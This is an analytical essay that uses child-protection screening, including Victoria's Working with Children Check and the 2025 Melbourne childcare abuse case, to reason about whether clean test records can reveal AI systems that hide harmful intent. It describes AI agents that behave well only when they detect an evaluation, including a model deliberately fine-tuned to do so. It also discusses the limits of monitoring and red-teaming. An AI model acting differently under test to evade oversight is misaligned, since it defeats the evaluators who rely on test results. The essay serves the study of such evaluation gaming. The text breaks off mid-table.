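# Past record or controlled environment: what child protection suggests about AI systems that may hide their intent

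## What a clean record tells you, and what it leaves open

Organisations regularly give newcomers access to people or things they could harm. A nursery hires a carer for small children. An intelligence agency gives an analyst a login to secret files. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) lets an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps) run commands on its servers. None of these organisations can observe intentions directly, but they can check what the newcomer has done before. They can also arrange the workplace so that someone with bad intentions could do little damage, or could not do it unseen.

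Screening means deciding whether to grant access based on a track record, which is the observed past behaviour of a person or AI system, including behaviour in tests. Whoever passes receives a clearance. Environmental control is any measure that acts on the setting rather than on who enters it. Its two main kinds are access restrictions, which limit what a person or AI system can reach or do, and monitoring, which means observing conduct during the work to deter harm, stop it or find it early.

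A shop that hires a cashier uses all of these. The manager calls the applicant's last employer (screening) and learns that the applicant worked there for three years without a cash shortfall (a track record). The till drawer opens only when the cashier rings up a sale (an access restriction), and a colleague counts the money each evening (monitoring). Suppose the applicant means to steal but plans to wait until after being promoted to key-holder. Until then, the cashier will be honest. This is concealed intent, a harmful aim that its holder hides by behaving well when observed or when acting on the aim would not be worthwhile.

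Guidance on protecting children makes similar distinctions. The CDC, the US public-health agency, lists screening, rules for interactions, monitoring of behaviour and safe environments as separate components of preventing abuse in youth organisations. Bravehearts' *Working with Children Checks Briefing Paper* (2025), from an Australian child-protection organisation, cautions that a clearance to work with children is not a character check, and that employers should use it alongside reference checks, supervision and codes of conduct. Neither body treats screening and environmental control as alternatives. How much weight to put on each is harder to decide and depends on what a clean record means.

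### Three explanations of a clean record

Take a carer with ten years in nurseries and no complaint on file. The likeliest explanation is that the carer is harmless.

The carer may also have done harm that nobody caught. A complaint reaches a file only if somebody notices the harm and reports it, and the person they tell writes it down. Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, a public inquiry, pointed out in its report on background checks, *Working with Children Checks* (2015), that screening agencies depend on reports to police and disciplinary bodies. Many victims' abuse was never reported to either, so an agency may clear someone who has already abused children. Doctors have the same trouble with side effects, because a trial that doesn't ask patients about dizziness, for example, will probably find very little of it. When a drug trial reports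 no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

The remaining explanation is that the carer has not yet been in circumstances in which they would do harm. A colleague may always have been in the room. The carer may have no harmful aim today but form one later, or may already have one and be waiting to act on it.

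Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a small artificial example of how this can happen with software. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails surround the bridge over the lava, but in real use half the layouts have no guardrails. One version of the agent avoids lava everywhere. Another steers by the guardrails and makes mistakes when they are missing. A third aims for the shortest route and takes the safe path only where guardrails are as dense as they are in the tests. All three can pass every test layout, so their test results look the same. Only the third has anything like concealed intent, since the second is merely fragile.

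Better reporting and record-sharing will uncover some of the harm that nobody caught. But if a carer has never had the occasion to do harm, even perfect records would show nothing, so that uncertainty needs a different remedy.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule sets out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Applied to a clearance, it runs like this in words: the chance that a cleared applicant has harmful intent equals the share of all applicants who have harmful intent and pass, divided by the share of all applicants who pass. With H for harmful intent and C for clearance:

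P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(C | H) × P(H) + P(C | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H | C) is the probability of H given C. P(H) is the base rate, the share of the population that has the property before any check.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Of 100,000 applicants, 1% have harmful intent. A weak check flags 10% of those people, and a strong check flags 80%. Both checks also raise false alarms on 1% of the harmless applicants.

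| Of 100,000 applicants | Weak check | Strong check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent, flagged | 100 | 800 |
| Harmful intent, cleared | 900 | 200 |
| Harmless, flagged (false alarms) | 990 | 990 |
| Harmless, cleared | 98,010 | 98,010 |
| Share of those cleared who have harmful intent | 0.91% | 0.20% |

The weak check lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.91%, so a clearance is almost no reassurance to an employer. The check also turns away 990 harmless people. The strong check cuts the risk to about a fifth of its original level. The 10% figure is invented, but a low figure is plausible for a check that covers only criminal records, because research cited by the Royal Commission indicates that most perpetrators had no earlier conviction for child abuse.

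The same rule is shorter when written with odds. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the chance that someone with harmful intent passes divided by the chance that a harmless person passes. Multiplying the odds of harmful intent before the check by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. For the weak check, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. (The table's 0.91% is similar only because the base rate is 1%.) For the strong check, it is 0.20 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.20. A pass is strong evidence of harmlessness when the ratio is near zero and weak evidence when it is near 1.

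The ratio describes the check, but the likelihood that someone who passed has harmful intent also depends on the base rate. If one applicant in a thousand had harmful intent, 0.09% of those cleared by the weak check would have it; if one in ten did, the figure would be 9.2%. Both groups would hold identical certificates despite a hundredfold difference in risk. For a newly trained AI model, the base rate is hard even to state, because nobody has a population of similar models with known intentions to count.

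Environmental control reduces expected harm by limiting opportunities. The expected harm from everyone cleared is the number of people with harmful intent among them, multiplied by the opportunities each one has, the chance that an opportunity leads to harm, and the damage done. Suppose each such person currently causes one incident a year, so the weak check leaves 900 incidents and the strong check 200. A rule that halves opportunities, for example by halving the hours any adult spends alone with a child, reduces those to 450 and 100. This reduction doesn't depend on anyone's record, and the manager does not need to know which people have harmful intent.

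The rule is not always better than screening. Without any check, the rule would leave 500 incidents, far fewer than the weak check alone but far more than the strong check alone. A check that flags half of the people with harmful intent would do as well as the rule. The rule also burdens everyone, including the 98,010 harmless people.

Halving the opportunities halves the harm only if harm is proportional to opportunity. Someone who takes each opportunity with a probability of 1% has an 18% chance of acting at least once in twenty opportunities and a 9.6% chance in ten, so halving the opportunities roughly halves the risk. Someone who takes each one with a probability of 30% has a 99.9% chance in twenty and still a 97% chance in ten. Where a single act does all the damage, as when an insider copies a whole archive, halving a determined person's opportunities achieves very little. The restriction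 has to bring the number of opportunities close to zero or limit what one act can do. The calculation also fails if people who lose one opportunity find another.

### When a pass carries no information

If applicants with harmful intent behave as well in the check as harmless ones, both groups pass equally often. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so passing does not change the odds that an applicant has harmful intent. In the worked example, 1% of those cleared would still have harmful intent. Repeating the check or making it harder would not help as long as both groups still passed at the same rate.

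Diesel cars provide a real example. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed in certain vehicles. The software detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only while a test was running. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. A pass could not distinguish these cars from clean ones, and more laboratory tests of the same kind would have produced more passes. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in 2014 a West Virginia University team and the International Council on Clean Transportation studied the cars' emissions in actual use, and regulators followed up on the suspicious results.

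Santos-Grueiro states the point as a theorem about AI systems. It assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that an agent can act on cues correlated with being tested, and that two possible sets of aims produce the same conduct in every tested situation but different conduct elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no method of scoring the test results can tell the two sets of aims apart. This follows almost immediately from the last assumption, so the theorem's relevance depends on whether real agents come close to satisfying it. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when an equivalent prompt lacked the signal. People can therefore build such a system with ordinary training methods. The experiment doesn't show whether one would arise without anyone intending it,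 though *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) mentions a model that almost never misbehaved in evaluations and frequently recognised them as evaluations.

The same analysis shows that an agent's behaviour in tests and in use can differ only to a limited extent. An agent can switch its conduct only on a difference it can perceive, so the gap cannot exceed a bound set by how much information is carried by the cues that distinguish a test from real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026) concludes in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that a larger and more aggressive set of tests may not reduce the problem, because the additional tests can carry the same cues. Removing the cues addresses the problem more directly, but some are hard to remove. For example, a shop can stage a test with a wallet left on the counter, but it will not readily stage one with the real safe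 left open, full and unwatched.

Most real tests fall somewhere between useless and decisive. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains what separates the two in red-teaming, where testers attack a model to provoke harmful output. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure cuts the odds by only a third, and five separate failures together cut them by less than the single failure in the first case. If both rates are 90%, a failure doesn't change the odds at all. To interpret a failed attack, testers therefore need its success rate against both unsafe and safe models. Measuring the rate for unsafe models requires a reference model known to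 be unsafe, and Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate.

A failed test reveals a fault no matter how many tests the system passed before, just as earlier honest days make no difference once a camera catches the cashier taking money. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can find specific faults and bound how often a system misbehaves under the tested conditions.

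### The rule of three

Those limits have a standard formula. Leave intent aside and ask only how often something goes wrong: if it has never gone wrong in n attempts, how high could the true rate still be? The statistician James Hanley and his co-author Abby Lippman-Hand gave doctors a rule of thumb for this in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, set out the reasoning for surgeons. If each attempt fails with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of n attempts with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that one cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

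(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when n is above about 30

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, meaning that if the rate were higher, a clean run of 3,000 would happen less than 5% of the time.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the highest rate of such injuries compatible with the data ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Short clean records of AI systems are even weaker evidence. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test protocol with three samples per prompt, in which 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed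 no failure. For each of those pairs, the failure rate could be as high as 63% by the exact formula.

For rare and grave events, the required numbers are enormous. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, they concluded that test-driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence of safety. The tolerable failure rate also depends on how often a task is done. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may be tolerable in a person who does something twice a week, but an AI agent that carries out a million tasks a month would fail about a thousand times a month at that rate.

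The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. An estimate requires returning to Bayes' rule and stating what seemed likely before the trials. After 3,000 clean trials, two textbook ways of expressing complete prior ignorance give average estimates of about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that, because supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting results, it is better to use what one already knows and state it openly.

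A clean record is weaker evidence when its runs are not independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports 456 runs by AI agents in which no run broke a particular rule. Treating the runs as independent puts the violation rate below 0.66%. But the runs covered only 114 distinct tasks, and an agent that handles a task properly once will probably do so again. Counting tasks instead of runs raises the limit to 2.6%. A clean count can also miss bad behaviour that the rule doesn't cover. In the same runs, no agent broke a rule that read "check usage before refuelling", but one agent checked the usage and then refuelled even though its own reading indicated that it shouldn't.

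The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the situations that matter. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking tests to use, a clean test result puts no limit on harm in use, because all the harm could occur in situations that the tests seldom or never include. Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write.

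The same condition applies to the carer in the nursery. Three thousand shifts without an incident, all worked beside a colleague, put a limit on how often this carer does harm when a colleague is present, but not on what the carer might do on a first shift alone. A manager who drops the two-adult rule because of that record is using evidence gathered under the rule to predict how the carer will behave without it.

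## Australia's Working with Children Check and the 2025 Melbourne childcare case

In Australia, a nursery carer needs a clearance from a government screening scheme, the Working with Children Check, which covers both paid staff and volunteers. Each state and territory runs its own version. New South Wales started the first in 2000 and Tasmania the last in 2014. *'A moment of reckoning'* (Florence and Tonkin, 2026), a research note from Victoria's parliamentary library, describes how far the versions still differ. A clearance lasts five years in most places, three in Queensland and Western Australia, and two in the Northern Territory. The minimum age at which a person needs one ranges from 14 to 18. The most important difference is in which records an assessor may use. Every scheme uses convictions, but only some use police intelligence, child-protection reports or court orders.

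Victoria, whose capital is Melbourne, had one of the least flexible schemes. In 2025 police there charged a childcare worker with abusing children in his care. He held a valid clearance, and the state rewrote its law within months.

### How Victoria's check worked before the reforms

Anyone doing child-related work in Victoria must have a check unless an exemption applies. On receiving an application, the screening authority looked for criminal charges, convictions, findings of guilt, and certain formal findings by disciplinary bodies and regulators. What it found determined what it had to do. The Victorian Government's *Chapter 4*, the part of the state's 2025 Rapid Child Safety Review that deals with the check, sets out the rules as they then stood:

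| What the records held | What the authority had to do |
|---|---|
| Category A: sex-offender reporting duties, or a charge or finding of guilt for a very serious offence such as murder, rape or a sexual offence against a child | Refuse, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Category B: a charge or finding of guilt for another serious offence, such as serious violence or a sexual offence against an adult | Refuse, unless a clearance would pose no unjustifiable risk to children |
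| Category C: any other offence, or a relevant disciplinary or regulatory finding | Grant, unless the applicant would pose an unjustifiable risk or a reasonable person would not let their own child have direct contact with the applicant |
| None of these | Grant |

A charge counted even before a trial. But if the search found nothing, the authority had to clear the applicant, even if police were investigating them, child-protection workers suspected them of harming children, or several unproven complaints against them were on file.

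Victoria received about 350,000 applications in 2023–24. Its screening authority was about a third the size of the one in New South Wales, which has 85 assessors. That suggests a staff of around 30, or nearly 12,000 applications per person. The process was largely automated, and so few people could hardly have reviewed every application themselves. For most applicants, a clearance probably meant that a computer had searched some databases and found no match.

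The authority reassessed people who already held a clearance if it learned of a new charge, a finding of guilt, a relevant disciplinary finding or a ban in another state. It was screening them again, using new entries in the same kinds of record. Officials often call this monitoring, although nobody was observing the worker with children.

Employers supplied some of those entries through the Reportable Conduct Scheme. The head of a childcare centre had three days after learning of an allegation that an employee had abused or mistreated a child to notify the Commission for Children and Young People, an independent state body. The centre then investigated its own employee and sent the Commission its findings. The Commission could pass the allegation to the screening authority only if it was "substantiated", meaning the investigation had concluded that the conduct happened.

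According to the Victorian Government review, the scheme covered about 12,000 organisations, and the Commission received 8,122 notifications containing more than 20,000 allegations between 2017 and 2024. The Commission reported that it gave low or minimal oversight to 85% of investigations.

When a clearance was withdrawn, the authority notified only the organisations that the worker had linked to it, and workers were responsible for linking employers. A worker who left out an employer could lose the clearance and keep working there.

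### What the Royal Commission concluded

The Royal Commission had examined Australia's checks ten years earlier and made 36 recommendations. It pointed out that assessors can use only what somebody has reported. According to Florence and Tonkin, the commissioners also heard that survivors take more than two decades on average to report child sexual abuse. On that average, a person who abuses a child at 25 would have a clean record until after 45, and could renew a five-year clearance four times.

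The commissioners also concluded that most perpetrators had no earlier conviction for child abuse, and that checks would have limited effectiveness against those people.

The commissioners also warned that checks can give the community "false comfort" where organisations lack other safety measures. A centre director who takes a clearance as proof of good character has less reason to call a previous employer, or to wonder why a new carer is so often alone with one child. Parents who trust the certificate may ask fewer questions. If people drop enough precautions, a check that stops some abusers could still leave children less safe than before. This is a plausible account of how people behave, but not a measured effect. The commissioners wanted to keep the check and add consistent national rules, a wider range of information for assessors and other safeguards.

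### Never convicted, or never suspected

Much of the case against relying on checks depends on the finding about earlier convictions. In the sentence that later reports quote, the commissioners referred to a majority without giving a percentage. Trainers and campaigners often say 90% but seldom name a study, and the figure appears to have no primary source in research on people who abuse children in organisations.

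Sandler, Freeman and Socia (2008), in *Does a Watched Pot Boil?*, analysed two decades of arrests for sexual offences in New York State and found that more than 95% were of first-time sex offenders. That is consistent with "most", but the figure does not carry over to childcare. The arrests included offences against adults, the study was not about people who worked with children, and a person's first arrest may not be for their first offence.

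The finding is less damaging to checks than it first appears, partly because a person with no conviction for child abuse may have a conviction for something else. Victoria's authority could refuse a clearance over serious violence or drug offences, so it could catch more abusers than just those already convicted of abusing a child.

The other is a selection effect. Suppose 1,000 people who would abuse children apply for jobs, 300 of them have relevant convictions, and the check stops all 300. An inquiry that later studied the abusers working in childcare would find that none had a relevant conviction, and might decide that the check was useless, although it had stopped 30% of the would-be abusers. Judging the check requires knowing how many dangerous applicants it turned away, and a study of abuse at work leaves those people out. This effect probably distorts the Royal Commission's evidence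 less than it distorts recent cases, because survivors take so long to report that much of the abuse the Commission heard about must have happened before any state had a check.

Someone who has never been convicted may still have been suspected of abuse. Alexander Jones, a youth worker in Melbourne, obtained a Victorian clearance and was later found guilty of sexually assaulting a 13-year-old boy. Years earlier, police in New South Wales had investigated Jones as a person of interest over similar offences, and that state's child-protection service had flagged him as a suspected abuser. Because police never charged him, the Victorian authority did not learn of the investigation or the flag when it assessed him. The Victorian Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, reported on the case in 2022. According to Florence and Tonkin, the Ombudsman concluded that the law would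 not have let the authority suspend or revoke the clearance even if it had known.

Godde, in *Goodstart*, reports another case, in which a large childcare provider dismissed an educator after substantiating allegations that he had groomed toddlers. He kept his clearance and worked in the sector for years afterwards. The government moved to cancel the clearance only when his employment history became public.

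In both cases the information existed, but limits on who could see it and act on it caused the failure. Counting convictions groups people like these with abusers whom nobody ever suspected. The evidence that most abusers had no conviction therefore doesn't show how many of them a better-informed check could have stopped.

### Whether screening reduces abuse

The Royal Commission asked researchers to find existing evaluations of pre-employment screening meant to prevent child sexual abuse. South, Shlonsky and Mildon (2015), in *Scoping Review*, searched the literature up to early 2014 and found 1,650 papers, of which 25 were relevant evaluations. Nineteen were retrospective surveys or case studies, including six public or ministerial inquiries, and four analysed submissions or hearings. None of the 25 rigorously tested whether screening changes the rate of abuse.

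The remaining two studies evaluated tools meant to predict which applicants would be at high risk of committing sexual offences. Both found such tools neither effective enough nor ethically feasible. Few applicants are abusers, so false alarms would far outnumber the abusers found, which is one reason to expect this result.

The lack of a rigorous test counts less against screening than it may seem to, because such a test would be very hard to run. One reason, according to South and colleagues, is that the rate of reported abuse by employees is unknown but probably low. Suppose that each year one worker in 10,000 is reported for abuse, and that screening halves this. A one-year trial would need about 470,000 workers with screening and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Victoria does not receive that many applications in a year. Someone would also have to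 agree to let half of the workers have contact with children without being screened.

So the best evidence for screening is indirect. Many of the evaluations described cases in which an employer skipped the checks and hired an unsuitable person who went on to abuse children. Some organisations did not enforce a ban even when they had evidence of abuse. These cases cannot show how often screening works, since inquiries investigate failures. But they do show that some abusers leave evidence that an ordinary check would find, so employers should run these checks.

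Deterrence adds to this, because someone who expects the check to find a conviction has little reason to apply. People who stay away for that reason don't appear in any statistics. South and colleagues think this effect may never be measurable, but that it would be wrong to disregard it. However, deterrence can only work on people with something in their records, and some of them may look for a role that is exempt from the check.

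Screening can also go beyond convictions. Almost all the evaluations that South and colleagues collected described criminal-record checks as necessary but insufficient, and they recommended using what the literature calls soft information: direct questions to previous employers, interviews about suitability for work with children, registers of suspected or proven abuse, and unexplained gaps in a work history. These recommendations are the evaluators' opinions, and South and colleagues did not grade the evaluations for quality.

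Victoria's Reportable Conduct Scheme is one way of collecting such information. Liana Buchanan, who ran it as Principal Commissioner for Children and Young People from its start until March 2025, told the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the Early Childhood Education and Care Sector in Victoria* (2025) that she was confident it had kept significant numbers of people out of work with children. She gave no count, and she was describing a scheme she had set up herself. Still, Florence and Tonkin report that she referred almost 2,000 people to have their clearances reassessed during her term, which suggests that employers' findings alert the authority to many people whom police records alone would miss.

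### The Melbourne case

On 1 July 2025 Victoria Police announced that they had charged Joshua Dale Brown, a 26-year-old childcare worker, with more than 70 offences. The charges concerned eight children under two at the Creative Garden centre in Point Cook, a suburb of Melbourne, between April 2022 and January 2023. Health authorities urged testing for infectious diseases for about 1,200 children (Sheehan, 2025, *What are Working with Children Checks*), and the number later rose to about 2,000. Police laid further charges in December, bringing the total to 156 (Victoria Police, *Further charges laid following alleged sexual assaults at Melbourne childcare centres*). Some of these charges are unrelated to childcare.

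As far as public reports show, no court has yet ruled on the allegations. At the latest reported hearing, in late May 2026, Brown pleaded not guilty to more than 150 charges and prosecutors withdrew six, according to Cosoleto in *Accused childcare pedophile case heads to higher court*. His barrister called these "holding pleas" and said that Brown accepted a significant amount of the offending but that the two sides still disagreed about which charges should proceed. The magistrate sent the case to the County Court for a directions hearing in June, and Brown remained in custody.

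Brown held a valid Working with Children Check throughout the period of the alleged offences. Police say he worked at 23 centres between January 2017 and May 2025; other reports give 20 or 24. Rasdien, in *Joshua Dale Brown*, reports the state premier's statement that Brown was not previously known to police. On those facts he belonged in the bottom row of the table, and the law required the authority to clear him. He was also about 18 when he started, so he had had little time to acquire a record.

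Some warnings came later. According to a report by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, republished as NZCity's *Victoria's children's commissioner concedes 'no-one' overseeing key decisions of office* (2025), one childcare company dismissed Brown in 2021 over his handling of an incident report. Three months later he started at Creative Garden. Bunch's *Accused abuser worked after childcare misconduct claims* reports that an April 2023 investigation by Creative Garden's owner, G8 Education, concluded that Brown had aggressively picked up and put down an upset child. The company gave him a written warning and put him on an improvement plan. In January 2024 it suspended him over new allegations, including that he had forcibly grabbed one child by the arm and another by the leg. He resigned, and the company considered the allegations proven. Neither investigation involved sexual misconduct.

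The company reported both matters to the authorities. A substantiated finding normally led to a review of the worker's clearance, but the Commission could choose not to refer one, and it chose not to refer Brown's. He then worked at 13 more centres. The families and the employer involved in an investigation learned its outcome, but his later employers did not.

Buchanan, who had made the decision, would not discuss the case at the Parliament of Victoria inquiry, but she did explain how she used the discretion. She said she withheld a finding only if it was the person's first, involved low-level conduct such as rough handling, and had no sexual element, and if the employer was providing training and supervision. She never did so for anyone with two findings. According to press reports, Brown had two, but Buchanan said she understood there was only one. If the reports are right, her own rule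 required a referral. Her successor, Meena Singh, told the ABC that nobody oversaw these decisions. The Commission withheld about 5% of substantiated matters.

A referral would have come too late for the eight children in the first set of charges, because both findings came after the alleged abuse at Creative Garden. If it had led to an immediate suspension in April 2023, it could have kept Brown out of the 13 later centres. How much harm that would have prevented depends partly on the later charges, which no court has tested.

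An alert employer might have noticed a warning sign earlier in Brown's work history. Sheehan, a professor of social work, argued that employers should look harder at these histories, and Brown's was fragmented, with twenty-three centres in a little over eight years, or a new one about every four months. Frequent job changes can be innocent, because childcare has many casual and agency staff, and a rule against them would exclude a lot of harmless people. But they are a good reason to telephone the last few employers, who might have mentioned the 2021 dismissal.

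Brown's arrest resulted from evidence on another man's device, not from the check or anyone at a childcare centre. Florence and Tonkin report that police arrested the man, Michael Simon Wilson, on rape charges in April 2025. On one of his devices they found child abuse material and evidence that Brown had sent it.

### Acting on unproven warnings

The government commissioned the Rapid Child Safety Review the day after the charges became public. Jay Weatherill, a former premier of South Australia, and Pamela White, a former senior public servant, led the review. Six weeks later they delivered 22 recommendations, including some on staffing, sightlines and cameras. The government accepted all of them, according to The Nightly's *Child protection organisations welcome child safety overhaul*.

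Their main criticism of the check was that Victoria could act only on formal outcomes. The authority could not refuse or reassess a clearance, or suspend one during an investigation, on the basis of credible but unproven information. Most other Australian authorities could refuse an applicant on that basis. New South Wales could also impose an immediate interim bar if there was a real and appreciable risk to children. According to the Victorian Government review, risk often shows in a pattern of incidents, none of which is serious enough or well enough evidenced to be substantiated on its own.

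Jones's case illustrates this criticism much better than Brown's, because the findings that the Commission is known to have held about Brown were substantiated and the law already allowed it to pass them on. Buchanan also confirmed that the Commission had sometimes wanted to warn the screening authority about someone but could not, and that the authority could not have acted on the warning anyway.

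Weatherill and White proposed pooling the warnings. A single regulator would run the check, the Reportable Conduct Scheme and the child safety standards for organisations. A new unit within the regulator would gather what they called "breadcrumbs" from police, child protection and employers, and trained assessors would assess them together. They also suggested looking at whether AI could safely help scan the information for patterns.

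An example with invented numbers shows why pooling complaints could work. Suppose 1% of carers have harmful intent, and that at each centre where they work, 10% of them attract an unproven complaint, compared with 2% of harmless carers. One complaint multiplies the odds of harmful intent by five, which raises the probability from 1% to about 5%. If the authority barred everyone with a single complaint, it would bar about 20 harmless carers for each dangerous one. But if a carer has worked at three centres and attracted a complaint at each, the odds are 125 times the original odds, and the probability is about 56%. Without pooling, each employer would know of only one complaint and could reasonably let it go.

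Even then, 44% of the carers with that record would be harmless. The probability that a carer is harmful also depends on how many centres they have worked in. If the three complaints came from twenty centres instead of three, it falls to about 23%, because the seventeen centres without a complaint count in the carer's favour. An assessor who adds up complaints without counting jobs will be unfair to people who change workplaces often, such as agency staff.

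The complaints must also be independent of one another. If the second centre watched the carer more suspiciously because it had heard about the first complaint, the second complaint adds less evidence than it seems to. If parents are quicker to suspect men than women, three complaints about a male carer may partly reflect the same prejudice. A pooled file can therefore make weak evidence look strong, and a carer who doesn't know what is in the file cannot correct it.

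Weatherill and White recommend giving Victoria's assessors structured risk-assessment tools like those in Queensland and New South Wales. This can be consistent with South and colleagues' finding that such tools do not work for screening applicants. Harmful intent is presumably much more common among people with several complaints on file than among applicants in general, so a tool with the same error rates would raise fewer false alarms for each dangerous person it found. The review's recommendation does not establish that the tools are accurate enough for this use.

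### What Victoria enacted, and the cost in fairness

Parliament acted on the easier points first. Under an Act passed in August 2025, anyone banned in another state or territory is automatically banned in Victoria, according to the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing's *Advice on amendments to the Worker Screening Act 2020 and operational impacts* (2025). The Act also widened the range of charges that lead to suspension and required the authority to immediately suspend any clearance it intends to revoke over a serious offence or disciplinary outcome. In November, Parliament created an independent regulator for early childhood services, which also keeps a register of their workers and where they have worked.

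A further Act, passed in December 2025, made the change on unproven allegations. The government had promised a power to reassess, refuse, suspend or revoke a clearance as soon as credible information arrived, and an intelligence unit to support it, in *Expanded Powers To Overhaul Child Safety System*, an announcement on the website of Lily D'Ambrosio, an MP. According to the Commission for Children and Young People's *Commission responds to incorrect coverage of the Working with Children Check* (2026), the Commission's child-safety powers passed to the Social Services Regulator on 23 February 2026. The regulator now also runs the check.

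*Victoria Overhauls Review Rights For Working With Children Clearances* (Parsons and Davine, 2026), written by two criminal defence lawyers, explains the current rules. Category C now includes "child safety risk information" from third parties, which can consist of unproven or unsubstantiated allegations. Someone can therefore lose a clearance, and with it the right to work or volunteer with children, without a charge or a disciplinary finding.

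The same reform reduced the ways to challenge such a decision. Until July 2026, a person could usually take it to the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed the facts afresh. For decisions made since 28 July 2026, only the regulator itself can do this. The person has 28 days to apply and must pay a $345.40 fee, which the regulator can waive for hardship. After that, the Supreme Court can consider whether the regulator made a legal error, but not whether it reached the right conclusion.

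Weatherill and White had recommended the change because they believed specialists in child safety should review these decisions, and New South Wales had recently made the same change. The reviewers in Victoria work in a separate branch from the original decision-makers and can consult an independent expert panel. The government acknowledged that removing the tribunal interferes with the right to a fair hearing, but considered this justified. Parsons and Davine regard the loss of independent oversight as the reform's most significant practical consequence. Their concern is fair, even though their clients are the people who stand to lose from the reform.

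Buchanan accepted that fairness to the accused matters but still supported the power to suspend, given the harm she had seen done to children. That is reasonable for suspension, which is temporary and can protect children during an investigation. A lasting ban is harder to defend when it rests on unproven reports and no independent body may reconsider it on the facts. Weaker evidence makes mistakes more likely, which strengthens the case for outside review, but Victoria lowered the standard of evidence and removed outside review in the same reform. It could have pooled the warnings and kept the tribunal, as it did for screening disability workers.

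The national parts are less complete. Western Australia did not pass its law to recognise other states' bans until August 2026, and the law was expected to take effect some months later, according to the Valuing Children Initiative's *Working with Children Check Changes Pass WA Parliament* (2026). In November 2025, the federal government announced a pilot of a system that would continuously check clearance holders against police and disciplinary records nationwide, with states joining over the following years.

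These measures give assessors more information about a person's past, but they would not help with a carer whom nobody has ever reported. Buchanan told the Parliament of Victoria inquiry that a stronger check would bring some gains, but that prevention mainly has to happen inside organisations, where colleagues need to notice when somebody behaves unusually with children or goes off alone with them more often than other staff do. She said this work had received less attention in 2025 than the check had.

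## Two-adult rules, sightlines and cameras in organisations for children

A rule that no adult may be alone with a child applies even to carers who have never been reported. Such measures come from a branch of criminology that dealt mostly with property crime and whose researchers began studying child abuse only in the 2000s.

### Situational prevention

Situational prevention means reducing offences by changing the opportunities, risks and excuses in a setting instead of changing or excluding offenders. Ronald Clarke, the criminologist who developed it, assumed that offenders choose to offend by weighing what they expect to gain against the effort and the chance of getting caught. They often do this badly, and much of what they weigh is in the immediate setting. Clarke's early scheme therefore had three headings: making crime harder, riskier and less rewarding. In 1997 he added a fourth,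 removing excuses. Another criminologist, Richard Wortley, objected that a setting can also prompt people to offend who had not planned to, and in 2003 Clarke and Derek Cornish added a fifth heading, reducing provocations. The scheme now lists 25 techniques.

Wortley and Smallbone (2006), in *Applying situational principles to sexual offenses against children*, adapted the scheme to child abuse. They believed the volume they edited for this purpose was the first systematic attempt in their field to do so. In a childcare centre, making every visitor report to the office raises the effort an offender must make. Forbidding staff to be alone with a child raises the offender's risk of being caught. A written code that spells out unacceptable conduct removes the excuse that nobody had said it was wrong.

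Wortley and Smallbone's argument that settings matter draws on a survey of convicted men in Queensland. On average, the men were 32 when they first abused a child. Almost half reported a single victim, and 93.5% had abused their own child or one they already knew. Wortley and Smallbone doubt that a man with a strong, lifelong urge to abuse would have resisted it until his thirties. They point out that many men begin to live with children or supervise them at about that age, so opportunity may explain the timing. But the men were describing themselves, and prisoners have reasons to admit only what the court already knows, so some may have started earlier without being discovered.

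### Predatory, opportunistic and situational offenders

The effect of a changed setting depends on how hard the offender will work to get round it. Wortley and Smallbone adapted three types of offender from Cornish and Clarke and estimated how common each was among 362 prisoners.

| Type | Part the setting plays | Share of prisoners | Expected effect of changing the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predatory | The offender seeks out or creates opportunities and treats obstacles as problems to solve | 23% | Fewer offences and better protection for particular children, but seldom complete prevention |
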